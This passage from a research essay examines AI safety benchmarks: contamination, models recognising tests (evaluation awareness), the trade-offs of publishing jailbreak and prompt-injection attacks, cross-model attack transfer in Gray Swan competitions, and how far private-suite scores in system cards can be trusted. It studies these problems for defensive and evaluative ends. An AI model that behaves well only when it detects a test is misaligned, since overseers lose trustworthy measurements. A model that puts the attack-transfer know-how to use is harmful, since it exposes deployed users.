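With 1,000 attacks, the winner would appear to let through about 17%, so larger sets reduce the problem. The problem is also smaller when the defences are similar and fail on the same attacks, because their scores then vary less. The calculation is the same whether or not the 50 developers can read the attacks.

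In the GuardNet project, Neves and colleagues compared several versions of their detector on the same 50 prompts. Raising the final version's threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased its F1 on those prompts from 0.77 to 0.92. On the JailbreakBench prompts, the F1 was 0.714. They warn against adjusting a threshold on the final test set and say that the result on the 50 prompts may be too optimistic. Some of the gap between the F1 scores on the two sets will also come from differences in the prompts' content.

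Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to give the analyst less information. Their method compares results on the held-out and training data. If the two differ by more than a set amount, the analyst sees the held-out result with random noise added. Otherwise, the analyst sees only the training result. AILuminate's broad grades also reveal less than an exact percentage would.

#### What happened with image recognition

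Repeated testing has sometimes done less damage in practice than the theory would allow. Researchers in image recognition used the same public test sets for years, choosing methods by their scores. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images for two of these sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10, a smaller set.

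But the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, and models that were better on the old images usually had an even larger lead on the new ones. If years of reuse had led researchers to favour methods that suited only the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder and that researchers had made real progress.

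This suggests that a public attack set could exaggerate every defence's strength and still show correctly which defence is best. In the evidence so far, whether the ranking holds depends on where the new items come from. When Zhang and colleagues generated a fresh set of jailbreaks by the same method, the ranking of models barely changed. Among the nine of ten guard models for which Young's study reports both scores, the ranking on public prompts was almost unrelated to the ranking on new ones (the rank correlation is about 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement). Much of this must be due to the different share of harmful prompts, which favoured guard models that flag too much.

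The analogy with photographs also has limits. A company that sells a filter has a good commercial reason to block well-known attacks, whereas an image classifier's developer gains little from blocking a particular photograph. Photographs also do not change in response to the classifier, as attacks can in response to a filter.

### Models that recognise a test

Even new and realistic attacks can give a misleading score if the model detects that it is being tested. For example, a tester might build a fake inbox in which every email arrived in the same minute and the company is called Example Ltd. These clues might lead an agent to treat the messages with more suspicion than it would in a real office. Keeping the inbox secret would not prevent this, because the agent would still see the clues during the test.

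Researchers look for this recognition, which they call evaluation awareness, by asking a model afterwards whether it was in a test, searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests, or training a classifier on its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such classifiers could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined, though not perfectly.

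Asking a model afterwards whether it was being tested and counting its unprompted remarks about being tested can give opposite answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from UK AISI on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, did so 12.5% of the time. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test without prompting 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who counted only these remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

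Donnelly and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a particular symbol to its answer when it believed it was in a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity using three families of existing methods, but none worked reliably. So a maintainer cannot yet use these methods to discard the runs in which a model recognised the test.

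A model that mentions testing has not always recognised a test. Before the extra training, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned that someone might be testing it in 14.0% of its responses to HarmBench and 7.5% of those to StrongREJECT, but also in 9.5% of its responses to messages from real users. Harmful requests may look like tests wherever they come from.

#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open-weight models harmful requests from HarmBench. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the unchanged requests, 13.2% when the prompt also said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said instead that the situation was real. If the models had behaved well only in tests, they should have complied more often when told that the situation was real. Both statements may just have made the models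 take the requests more seriously.

Individual results differed widely from the averages. One of these statements lowered a single model's compliance by 44.3 percentage points. Of the 15 correlations Nayan and colleagues calculated between different measures of test awareness, only one was statistically significant. It was a strong negative correlation (−0.79), in which models that were better at recognising tests were less resistant to the way a request was framed. Some models were recognising the usual layout of benchmark questions more than the tests themselves. When Nayan and colleagues varied the layout independently of the purpose, the AUC of one Google model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing.

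Experiments that edit a model's reasoning mostly find small effects. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compares responses that kept a remark about a safety test in the model's reasoning with responses where the researchers cut the remark. Among responses with no later remarks about tests, keeping the remark raised the refusal rate by 3.94 percentage points. The paper warns that these two groups may also differ in other ways. Donnelly and colleagues cite another study in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on open-weight models.

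Other experiments seemed to show larger effects by altering a model's internal activity, but there is reason to interpret them cautiously. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found 5,000 neurons in QwQ-32B that behave differently when the model writes about being in a test, and held them at their normal level. The model almost stopped mentioning tests and also refused fewer harmful requests. But it refused less often even in responses that would not have mentioned a test. The missing remarks explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals, while about half of the fall came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing. Suppressing such neurons can therefore make a model less safe without showing that its safety depended on recognising the test.

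Test recognition probably inflates some scores, but current evidence does not support a general correction. It can still stop an evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

Publishing a benchmark's design could also make it easier for models to recognise the test. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) suggesting that models score as safer after learning how tests work, even when they never mention being in one. A maintainer who withholds every attack but describes the scenarios in detail may still teach future models what the test looks like. The maintainer can reduce this risk by basing scenarios on real work and varying their details.

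### A comparison that could separate the causes

Most of these studies compare public items with new ones that also differ in style, difficulty or purpose. A better experiment would test the same defence on the public items, on unseen items from the same source, and on new items from a different source. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time on the public items, 12% on unseen items from the same source and 30% on items from the new source. The first rise, of 7 points, would probably be due to exposure to the public items. The further rise of 18 points would come from the change of source, and withholding the original items could not have prevented it.

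Fomin's results provide part of this comparison. Fomin reports an AUC of 0.996 on the usual test, 0.997 on official test sets from six of the same datasets, and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. The groups of prompts are not identical, but the pattern suggests that the change of source caused nearly all of the drop. Fomin does not report a score for prompts the detectors had trained on, so the results don't measure the effect of contamination. AILuminate's practice and official sets could be used to measure that effect for chat models, since MLCommons designed them to be equivalent.

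The sets need the same share of harmful items, the same judge and the same number of attempts, or the comparison will repeat the problems in Young's study. They also need to be large, because with 100 attacks in each set, the 7-point difference between 5% and 12% has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so the apparent effect of exposure could be chance. With 400 in each, the margin is just under 4 points.

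The difference in scores between public and unseen attacks from the same source would still combine the effects of contamination, where test items appear in the training data, and tuning through repeated testing. Only the developer's records of training data and test runs could separate the two. The tester could check whether the model recognises tests by presenting the same attacks in a typical benchmark layout and in a convincing copy of ordinary work.

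It is harder to tell whether a new source of attacks is simply more difficult. A tester can get some idea by including defences finished before the public set appeared, which could not have been trained on it or tuned to it. If these older defences also do much worse on the new items, the new items are probably more difficult, but if only the later defences do worse, exposure to the public set is the more likely explanation.

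## Whether published attacks help attackers more than defenders

Anyone who reads a published attack can try it on a product that people use, but the attack can also show the product's maker what to fix. Security researchers have argued over this trade-off in ordinary software for decades, and AI researchers have borrowed many of their arguments.

### Full and coordinated disclosure in software

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a popular web browser. Under full disclosure, she publishes all the details immediately. Under coordinated disclosure, she tells the browser's maker first and publishes later, when a fix is ready or an agreed deadline passes.

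Researchers adopted full disclosure because vendors were not fixing the flaws they reported. Schneier (2008), in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, recalls that when researchers reported flaws privately, vendors routinely ignored them and sometimes threatened to sue. Researchers then tried announcing that a flaw existed without giving details, and vendors denied it or called it theoretical. Vendors started to fix flaws quickly and consistently only after full publication became normal.

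Coordinated disclosure relies on the same pressure. Advance notice gives the vendor time to write a fix before attackers learn of the flaw, and the deadline stops the vendor from putting off the work forever. Schneier thinks vendors still act mainly because researchers might publish. *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000), published by the computing association USENIX, reports that a handful of security professionals had begun to challenge full disclosure openly, though it attributes the practice to vendors' poor record.

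There is some evidence on what attackers do after publication. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* notes that such data are rare, and cites one main exception, in which Browne and colleagues found that the total number of exploits grows roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure:

N(t) ≈ C × √t

C is a constant that depends on the flaw. If the formula holds for a year, half of that year's exploits happen in the first three months. A fix that reaches everyone after one month comes too late for about 29% of them, and one that reaches everyone after six months comes too late for about 71%.

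*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares software flaws published in full with flaws whose disclosure was limited. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, but the total volume of attacks did not change. Earlier attacks can still do more damage, because fewer users will have installed a fix. The effect was larger when people reported many flaws, perhaps because attackers deliberately strike when defenders are busy. Flaws that researchers choose to publish in full may also differ from the others, so publication may not explain the whole difference.

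### What attackers and defenders learn from publication

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, an American law professor, sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. He wanted to explain why programmers say "there is no security through obscurity" while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships."

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
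|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

An army gains little by publishing a map of its minefield, since its own soldiers can get the map through the chain of command and the enemy could use it. Publishing software's code is more likely to help defenders if attackers would have found the flaws anyway and outside programmers help to fix them. Swire warns that supporters of open source make three assumptions that often fail to hold: that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to others who need them.

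How much attackers already know depends partly on how often they can try. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of a pit a homeowner hides under leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but a trespasser who escapes will walk around it next time and can tell his friends. The homeowner can restore the surprise by filling in the pit and digging another. A hidden camera stays useful longer, because people can walk past it without noticing.

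*Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, explains that Swire uses a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Swire's model uses rankings of high and low, not numbers. For a chatbot, L is usually high, because attackers can read each reply and adjust their next message.

Withholding a benchmark's attack differs from hiding a defence, such as a concealed pit, because it keeps a weakness secret. The secrecy helps until someone else finds the weakness, which will probably happen if testing the system takes little effort.

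How easily an attacker can keep trying depends on where the system runs. In a mailing-list discussion of Swire's paper, Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, responded to Swire on whether an attacker can run a program as many times as needed. Swire answered that this isn't always possible when the program runs on someone else's computer. The same distinction applies to language models. A company that hosts its own model can limit attempts and close suspicious accounts, while someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can attack it in private for as long as they like.

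#### A simple calculation

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, expand these ideas into a longer list of factors. For attackers, they ask whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, they ask how many more people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

A simplified calculation, which is not theirs, shows how some of these factors combine. Suppose attackers who know about a flaw do damage D each week until the vendor fixes it. The fix takes t weeks if a researcher publishes the flaw and T weeks if nobody does, and there is a probability q that attackers already know about it. Then

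expected damage with publication = D × t

expected damage without publication = q × D × T

so publication reduces the damage when q is greater than t/T. If publication cuts the time to a fix from 40 weeks to 4, it is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 10% chance that attackers already know. If it cuts the time only from 40 weeks to 30, that chance has to be above 75%. If publication does not speed up the fix at all, it can only add to the damage.

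Telling the vendor privately would be better than either if the vendor worked just as fast, since the expected damage would be q × D × t. Schneier's history suggests that vendors worked more slowly when nobody threatened to publish. The calculation also treats all attackers as one group and assumes that the fix works completely, which is a much bigger assumption for a language model than for a browser.

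### What the maker of a language model can fix

Shevlane and Dafoe explain why disclosure works well for ordinary software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users' computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. He knew of no simple and completely effective fix except giving up master keys, which would mean changing locks throughout the building.

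Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in software. Their paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator whose largest version OpenAI held back in 2019, fearing that people would use it to write fake reviews and news. OpenAI called its gradual release an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from software security. Critics also borrowed arguments from software security, such as the claim that attackers could easily build their own version. One critic objected to OpenAI's delay of several months because software researchers often wait only about a month.

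Their conclusion does not carry over directly to jailbreaks. Nobody could send a patch to everyone who might read a fake news story, but a chatbot's maker can respond to a jailbreak. In that respect, a jailbreak is closer to a software flaw than GPT-2 was.

However, companies seldom fix the weakness that a published attack exposes. They can quickly add a filter for the attack string to a hosted model, which protects every user at once. But the weakness remains, and the tests of adaptive attacks showed that an attacker can often get past the filter by changing the wording. Retraining may help more, but it takes longer, and its effects on attacks left out of the training are uncertain.

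The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Gray Swan's most recent competition, offers some evidence that weaknesses disappear slowly. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies and found that two of the three most successful were classic forms of persuasion that researchers had discussed well before the competition. Publishing them had evidently not led to a complete fix. Because they were already public, publishing the general idea again would tell attackers little.

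Developers can make newer models more resistant to attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, a later model that had not been in the competition. But this protects only people who move to the newer model. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded or make them install a safer version.

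A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also limit what the model can do. TAIRC's *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to restrict the model's use of tools with fixed rules outside the model. If an email assistant cannot send files to new addresses without the user's approval, an attack that tells it to do so fails however persuasive the wording is. Warnings about prompt injection can therefore lead to a lasting fix even when retraining cannot provide one. But to add such a rule, the company needs to know only what went wrong, and it seldom needs the exact attack string for that.

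### Attacks that work on several companies' models

A flaw in one company's browser usually affects only that browser. But some attacks on language models work on many companies' products, so publishing an attack on one model can put users of others at risk.

To measure this, Dziemian and colleagues ran the 2,679 attacks on all 13 models from the competition, including the one each attack had originally beaten, and on two others. The success rate for the whole set ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B. Success depended heavily on which model an attack had first beaten.

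| Attacks that first beat | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | More than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

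An attack that worked on the strongest model had a good chance of working on any of the others, but attacks that worked on weak models seldom worked on strong ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on strong models exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough for weak models.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same pattern, but CAISI helped design the analysis, so this is not independent confirmation. Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in their smaller study, where attacks on GPT-5.4 often worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro seldom worked on GPT-5.4.

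#### How far to trust the 44–81% range

The range comes from only 44 attacks, each run once per model. With so few, a measured rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, even if the attacks were independent. They probably weren't, since participants often reused a template. Participants could also adapt an attack for other models after seeing it work on one, which Dziemian and colleagues say may have made attacks seem more transferable.

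The scenarios may also explain part of the result. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. If those scenarios were easier for attackers on every model, attacks taken from them would succeed often on other models even without being unusually strong. It would be fairer to compare attacks on strong and weak models within the same scenario. The gap between 44–81% in one direction and 0–1% in the other is too wide for small samples to explain, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the attacks' wording.

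#### Templates that work in many scenarios

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for attacks that worked in several scenarios with only small changes. They converted each successful attack into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and linked attacks whose similarity was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. They kept groups that covered at least three scenarios.

The largest of these five groups was the template mentioned earlier, whose 63 versions worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The other four worked in eight, seven, five and three scenarios. The groups contain only successful attacks, and the same template may also have failed many times, so its success in 21 scenarios shows how widely it can work but not how reliably.

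Even so, the template is a good example of what a maintainer might want to withhold. An attacker could adapt it to a different purpose by changing only a few words. When participants discovered templates that worked widely, the number of successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply.

#### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan's earlier ART competition had different scenarios and mostly older models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on that competition, reports that attacks on more robust models tended to work on less robust ones, and suggests using this to measure an attack's strength. Models from the same company, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses. Less robust models were vulnerable to attacks developed against almost any other model. Attacks that had beaten OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred especially well, and o3-mini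 and Llama 3.3 70B were among the easiest targets.

The paper also tested a template into which an attacker could insert a plain request. The template succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R, so the same text worked on models from three companies. The ART attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, neither of which had been in the competition. A published attack can therefore threaten models released after the attack was written.

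Attacks transferred in the same direction in the 2025 and 2026 results, so it is less likely that one unusual set of scenarios produced the pattern. However, Gray Swan ran both competitions and chose their scenarios, and the tests took place in simulated environments. The results show that attackers can often copy attacks between products, but they don't measure how many criminals do so.

#### Why transfer makes deadlines harder to set

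Coordinated disclosure is simplest when only one vendor has to fix the flaw. If an attack works on nine models, the researcher has to tell several companies, and each will need a different amount of time to respond. Publishing after the fastest company has responded would expose the others' users, but waiting for the slowest might mean never publishing, especially if one of the models is open-weight and old copies stay in use.

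Under Gray Swan's sharing arrangement, no company receives the attacks on its competitors' closed models. OpenAI, for example, would not receive an attack submitted only against Claude Opus 4.5, even though such attacks were the most likely to work on OpenAI's models. Withholding these attacks keeps the test fair, but it also means that OpenAI is not warned about the attacks it most needs to know about.

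### How Gray Swan chose the 95 published attacks

Gray Swan used the transfer results to decide what to publish, releasing only attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B and on no closed model in the replay. It published 95 of the benchmark's 276 attacks that first worked on Qwen, or about a third. If Gray Swan published every qualifying attack, the other 181 must each have worked on at least one closed model. Attacks that work on a weak model rarely work on the strongest models, but they often work on other weak models, several of which are closed.

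Each attack ran only once on each model, so a failure in the replay does not prove that it never works. There were ten closed models in the replay. An attack with a 5% chance of success on each would fail on all ten with a probability of

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

if the results were independent. Some of the 95 may therefore work occasionally on a closed model. Running each attack ten times would catch nearly all of these. It would also make the published sample smaller, and weaker still compared with the attacks that Gray Swan withholds.

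The rule gives no similar protection to users of open-weight models. All 95 attacks worked on Qwen, and Gray Swan did not require them to fail on DeepSeek, Kimi or other open models. Nobody can update the existing copies of these models either. On Swire's reasoning, though, publishing attacks on an open-weight model helps attackers less than publishing attacks on a hosted one, because anyone who has downloaded the model can already search for attacks privately. Publication most helps people who could not or would not do that search themselves.

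Shevlane and Dafoe place people who can use published knowledge but could not discover it themselves in a "Goldilocks zone". For most scientific research this zone is fairly narrow, because readers need skill and equipment to apply the findings. Using an attack string requires neither, so nearly everyone who could not have written it can still paste it. In the 2026 competition, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity and a similar share of the successes. If skill is as uneven among criminals, most of them would benefit from a good list of attacks.

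#### Describing an attack without printing it

Publishing a description of an attack strategy helps attackers much less than publishing the attack string itself. The best of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 3.2% for all attempts, so an attacker who knew only its name would gain very little. But an attacker who copied a string that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed at least 44% of the time on most other models in similar conditions.

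Dziemian and colleagues follow this distinction only in part. They describe the five widely effective templates in general terms to prevent misuse, but also print simplified or redacted examples of most strategies. The ART paper prints shortened attacks too. Chao and colleagues, by contrast, published all the strings in JailbreakBench.

TAIRC, a research group, proposes a more systematic approach that divides the results into three records. A public report would cover which version of a system failed, what kind of harm followed, whether the maker has fixed the fault and what risks remain. A restricted record would include the exact attacks and full transcripts for authorised reviewers. A third record would give the affected company what it needs to reproduce and repair the fault. TAIRC bases this proposal on general US guidance for reporting software flaws, which does not specifically cover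 prompt injection. It also acknowledges that a company could use the restricted record to hide embarrassing results, so it would require the public report to disclose every serious failure.

### The case against withholding

Those who favour publication argue that attackers will find the withheld attacks anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this matters when attackers can find the attacks themselves. But they reject the related argument that one group may as well publish because another soon will. If every group reasons this way, all of them publish, so Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that each group ask what decision it would want the whole field to make.

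The 2026 competition gives mixed evidence on rediscovery. Participants kept finding new successful attacks at a roughly constant rate, so withholding a few thousand strings will not stop a skilled and patient attacker. But each of the four groups of attacks that covered the most scenarios came from a single participant. None of the hundreds of other people competing for prizes submitted a successful attack similar enough to join the group that worked in 21 scenarios. Nine people contributed to the remaining group, possibly because they already knew the same technique. The competition lasted only three weeks, and other participants often broke the same scenarios in other ways. A specific template may therefore stay secret for a while even if other attackers find the weakness it exploits.

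Another argument for publishing is that companies fix flaws that are public. Schneier's account supports this for software, and the popular jailbreak template that stopped working on two OpenAI models may be an example in AI. A company that asks a researcher to withhold an attack may be worried about its customers, its sales or both. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* separates whether secrecy improves security from whether it helps a company against its rivals.

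A benchmark can put public pressure on companies without publishing its attacks. Gray Swan published success rates for 13 named models, which gives the company whose model did worst a reason to improve even though nobody can download the attacks. This may work less well if the company disputes the result. Schneier recounts that vendors dismissed flaws as theoretical when researchers announced them without details. A benchmark's maintainer can answer such a denial by letting a government institute reproduce the attack, if the institute is willing to say publicly what it found.

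The strongest objection to sharing attacks privately is that it leaves out defenders who aren't part of the arrangement. Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many third-party users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and nobody with the authority to make them adopt a defence. These conditions are a fairly good match for the many businesses that build products on language models. A small firm running a customer service agent on a downloaded model receives none of the attacks that Gray Swan shares privately, and may not know that its model is vulnerable.

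A firm that deploys an AI agent can use a general warning to restrict the agent's tools, but not to check whether its filter stops the attacks in question. It could test the filter on the 95 public attacks or ask Gray Swan for an evaluation on the full benchmark, though the public attacks may be easier to block than the ones criminals would most want.

A maintainer could help these firms by publishing more attacks as they stop working. Every few months, it could run each withheld string several times on current models and release the strings that no longer work on any hosted model. Publication would then depend on a test of whether it is still dangerous, rather than on a fixed deadline as in software disclosure. Old copies of open-weight models would remain exposed, so the maintainer would also have to check how widely people still use them and warn their operators before each release.

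## Whether outsiders can trust a score from a private suite

A reader who cannot see a benchmark's attacks has to trust whoever keeps them. The attacks may make a poor test, the keeper may favour one of the companies it scores, or the attacks may already have leaked. These problems are separate, so a suite that has never leaked can still be badly built.

### The injection scores for Claude Opus 5

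Many scores from private suites first appear in system cards, the test reports developers publish with new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes results from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The lowest rate for another company's model was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%.

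Others quickly repeated the numbers. Schneier (2026) reposted the comparison in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* and called the chart interesting. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the fall from 5.5% to 2.0%.

The benchmark behind them has 28 new scenarios and succeeds the set of 41 that Dziemian and colleagues described. The table shows what a reader can learn about the benchmark from the card.

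| Question | What Anthropic discloses | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the test? | 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks | How often each attack ran |
| How old are the attacks? | They date from the first quarter of 2026 | Whether any company had them before July |
| How were they chosen? | They worked on several of the target models | Which models, and how well an attack had to work |
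| Did all models face the same conditions? | Claude ran without extra safeguards, and other models ran as the public gets them | Which of the other models had safeguards |
| Had Anthropic trained on similar attacks? | Nothing specific to this benchmark | Which attacks it received, when, and how it used them |

Even these few details help outsiders interpret the scores. If the score is an average over scenarios, the difference between 2.0% and 5.5% is about one scenario in 28. The difference in safeguards cannot explain Claude's lead, because any extra safeguards would have helped the other companies' models. The choice of attacks is a more serious concern. Anthropic warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because competition participants had attacked that model.

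### What changed by September

In September, Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with results from a larger version of the benchmark, which had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5's score at 15 attempts was now 4.8%. Fable 5.1 did best at 1.0%, and the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%. The best outside model had been eight times as easy to break as Opus 5 in July, but was less than twice as easy to break in September.

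Part of the rise probably comes from the new scenarios. If Opus 5 had stayed at 2.0% on the original 28, it would have to average about 13.5% on the nine new ones to reach 4.8% overall. The system under test had also changed, because Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its standard safety classifiers on, and these sometimes pass a request to the older Opus 4.8 to answer. Anthropic reports that this made no real difference to Fable 5.1 on the benchmark, but does not report its effect on Opus 5.

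The September card also gives counts that the July account of the benchmark lacked. Fable 5.1 was run 7,124 times, about four times per attack, and failed five times. If the runs were independent, the true failure rate per attempt could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%, still well below Opus 5's 0.4%.

Anthropic also dropped some older models from the comparison. Participants in a competition tailor their attacks to the models in it, so those models usually do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that were not in it. This is a fair reason for leaving them out, but it is unclear how much the same problem affected the July comparison.

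#### A stronger attacker

Whether the suite is a sound test depends on what a reader wants to conclude from it. The benchmark replays fixed attacks, which Anthropic warns in both cards can give a false sense of security. Anthropic also reports results from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to break agents. The table compares two Claude models, both with extended thinking and without prompt-injection filters. The benchmark figures are for 15 attempts and the Shade figures are per attempt.

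| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark (July) | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Shade on coding tasks (July) | 0.56% | 0.31% |
| The same version of Shade (September) | 2.68% | 0.3% |
| A stronger version of Shade (September) | 90.93% | 19.47% |

Opus 5 beats Sonnet 5 on the benchmark but does much worse against the stronger attacker, which broke Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained this attacker on the same 40 scenarios, and Anthropic considers it far more capable than attackers in real use are likely to be. Some of Opus 5's September results also partly reflect Opus 4.8, which supplied 57% of the valid responses in the test with the older version of Shade. But Anthropic says the stronger version beat Opus 5 itself as well.

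The benchmark's 2.0% is therefore a reasonable measure of how Opus 5 handles attacks people wrote for other models several months earlier, but a very poor estimate of what a determined attacker could do. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 90.93% figure itself.

Readers also depend on how a developer describes a test. In July, Anthropic called its browser test adaptive. In September, it said that testers had written the browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. If the July test worked the same way, it was a static test for Opus 5.

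### Whether Anthropic had trained on related attacks

Anthropic received attacks on its own models to train on under Gray Swan's sharing arrangement for the earlier competition. In its July card, Anthropic lists other model developers among the partners who built the new benchmark, but doesn't say whether it received attacks from the new competition or used any in training. It does say that the 129 environments in its own browser test never appeared in training.

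None of this shows that Anthropic gamed the benchmark, since Gray Swan shares attacks so that companies can fix their models. Opus 5 also did much better than Opus 4.8 on the July coding and browser tests, which used different scenarios, though training on shared attacks could have produced some of that improvement too.

Anthropic could settle part of the question by publishing what it received, when, and whether it trained on it. Gray Swan could settle more by dividing the benchmark into attacks that Anthropic had received and attacks that it had not, keeping all versions of a template in the same group. If, for example, 0.1% of the first group and 0.6% of the second succeeded against Opus 5, that would suggest that some of its resistance is limited to familiar attacks.

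The first group would probably be harder to resist, though, because attacks that have beaten a Claude model tend to be stronger than the rest. Gray Swan would need to run both groups on a model whose developer had received neither. If the first group succeeded more often than the second against that model but less often against Opus 5, exposure would be the likely explanation.

### Who chooses the attacks and who pays

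The two cards differ on who selected the attacks. Anthropic wrote "we selected 1,130 attacks" in July, but in September it wrote that Gray Swan had selected the 1,804. The "we" in July may refer loosely to all the partners. But if Anthropic helped choose the attacks for a test of its own model, readers should know, even if it chose them fairly.

Gray Swan also depends on the industry it measures. AI companies have sponsored its competitions, and it sells them testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, lists four Gray Swan tests among its outside evaluations, including the injection benchmark. Gray Swan therefore has a reason to please its customers, but also a reason not to favour any of them, because the others would stop trusting its scores.

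MLCommons has similar ties. Its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* thanks the sponsors of the AILuminate benchmark and lists Amazon and Anthropic in the working group behind it. Developers know a lot about how their models fail, so excluding them would probably make the benchmark worse, but readers can reasonably ask which members see the official prompts.

#### FrontierMath

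The dispute over FrontierMath shows how damaging late disclosure can be. The research group Epoch AI built this benchmark of very hard mathematics problems and keeps most of it private. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the work until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. Epoch then confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, which some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known.

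According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and a held-out set that OpenAI could not see would allow an independent check. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken the agreement, but people who had assumed OpenAI had not seen the problems now had to rely on a promise they had not known about. The held-out set was the right kind of remedy because a good score on it would not depend on that promise. Gray Swan's arrangement is better in that Dziemian and colleagues publicly described what each company would receive.

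#### Chatbot Arena

Researchers found in 2025 that companies including Meta had tested many private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on visitors' votes, and published only the best results. Companies with closed models also received far more of the site's data than open-source developers did, which made it easier for them to tune their models to the ranking.

A company could test several versions of its system on a private attack suite and report only the one that got the luckiest score. The suite's keeper can prevent this by publishing how many versions each company has tested and by requiring the company to name the version it wants on record before the test begins.

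### How private attacks get out

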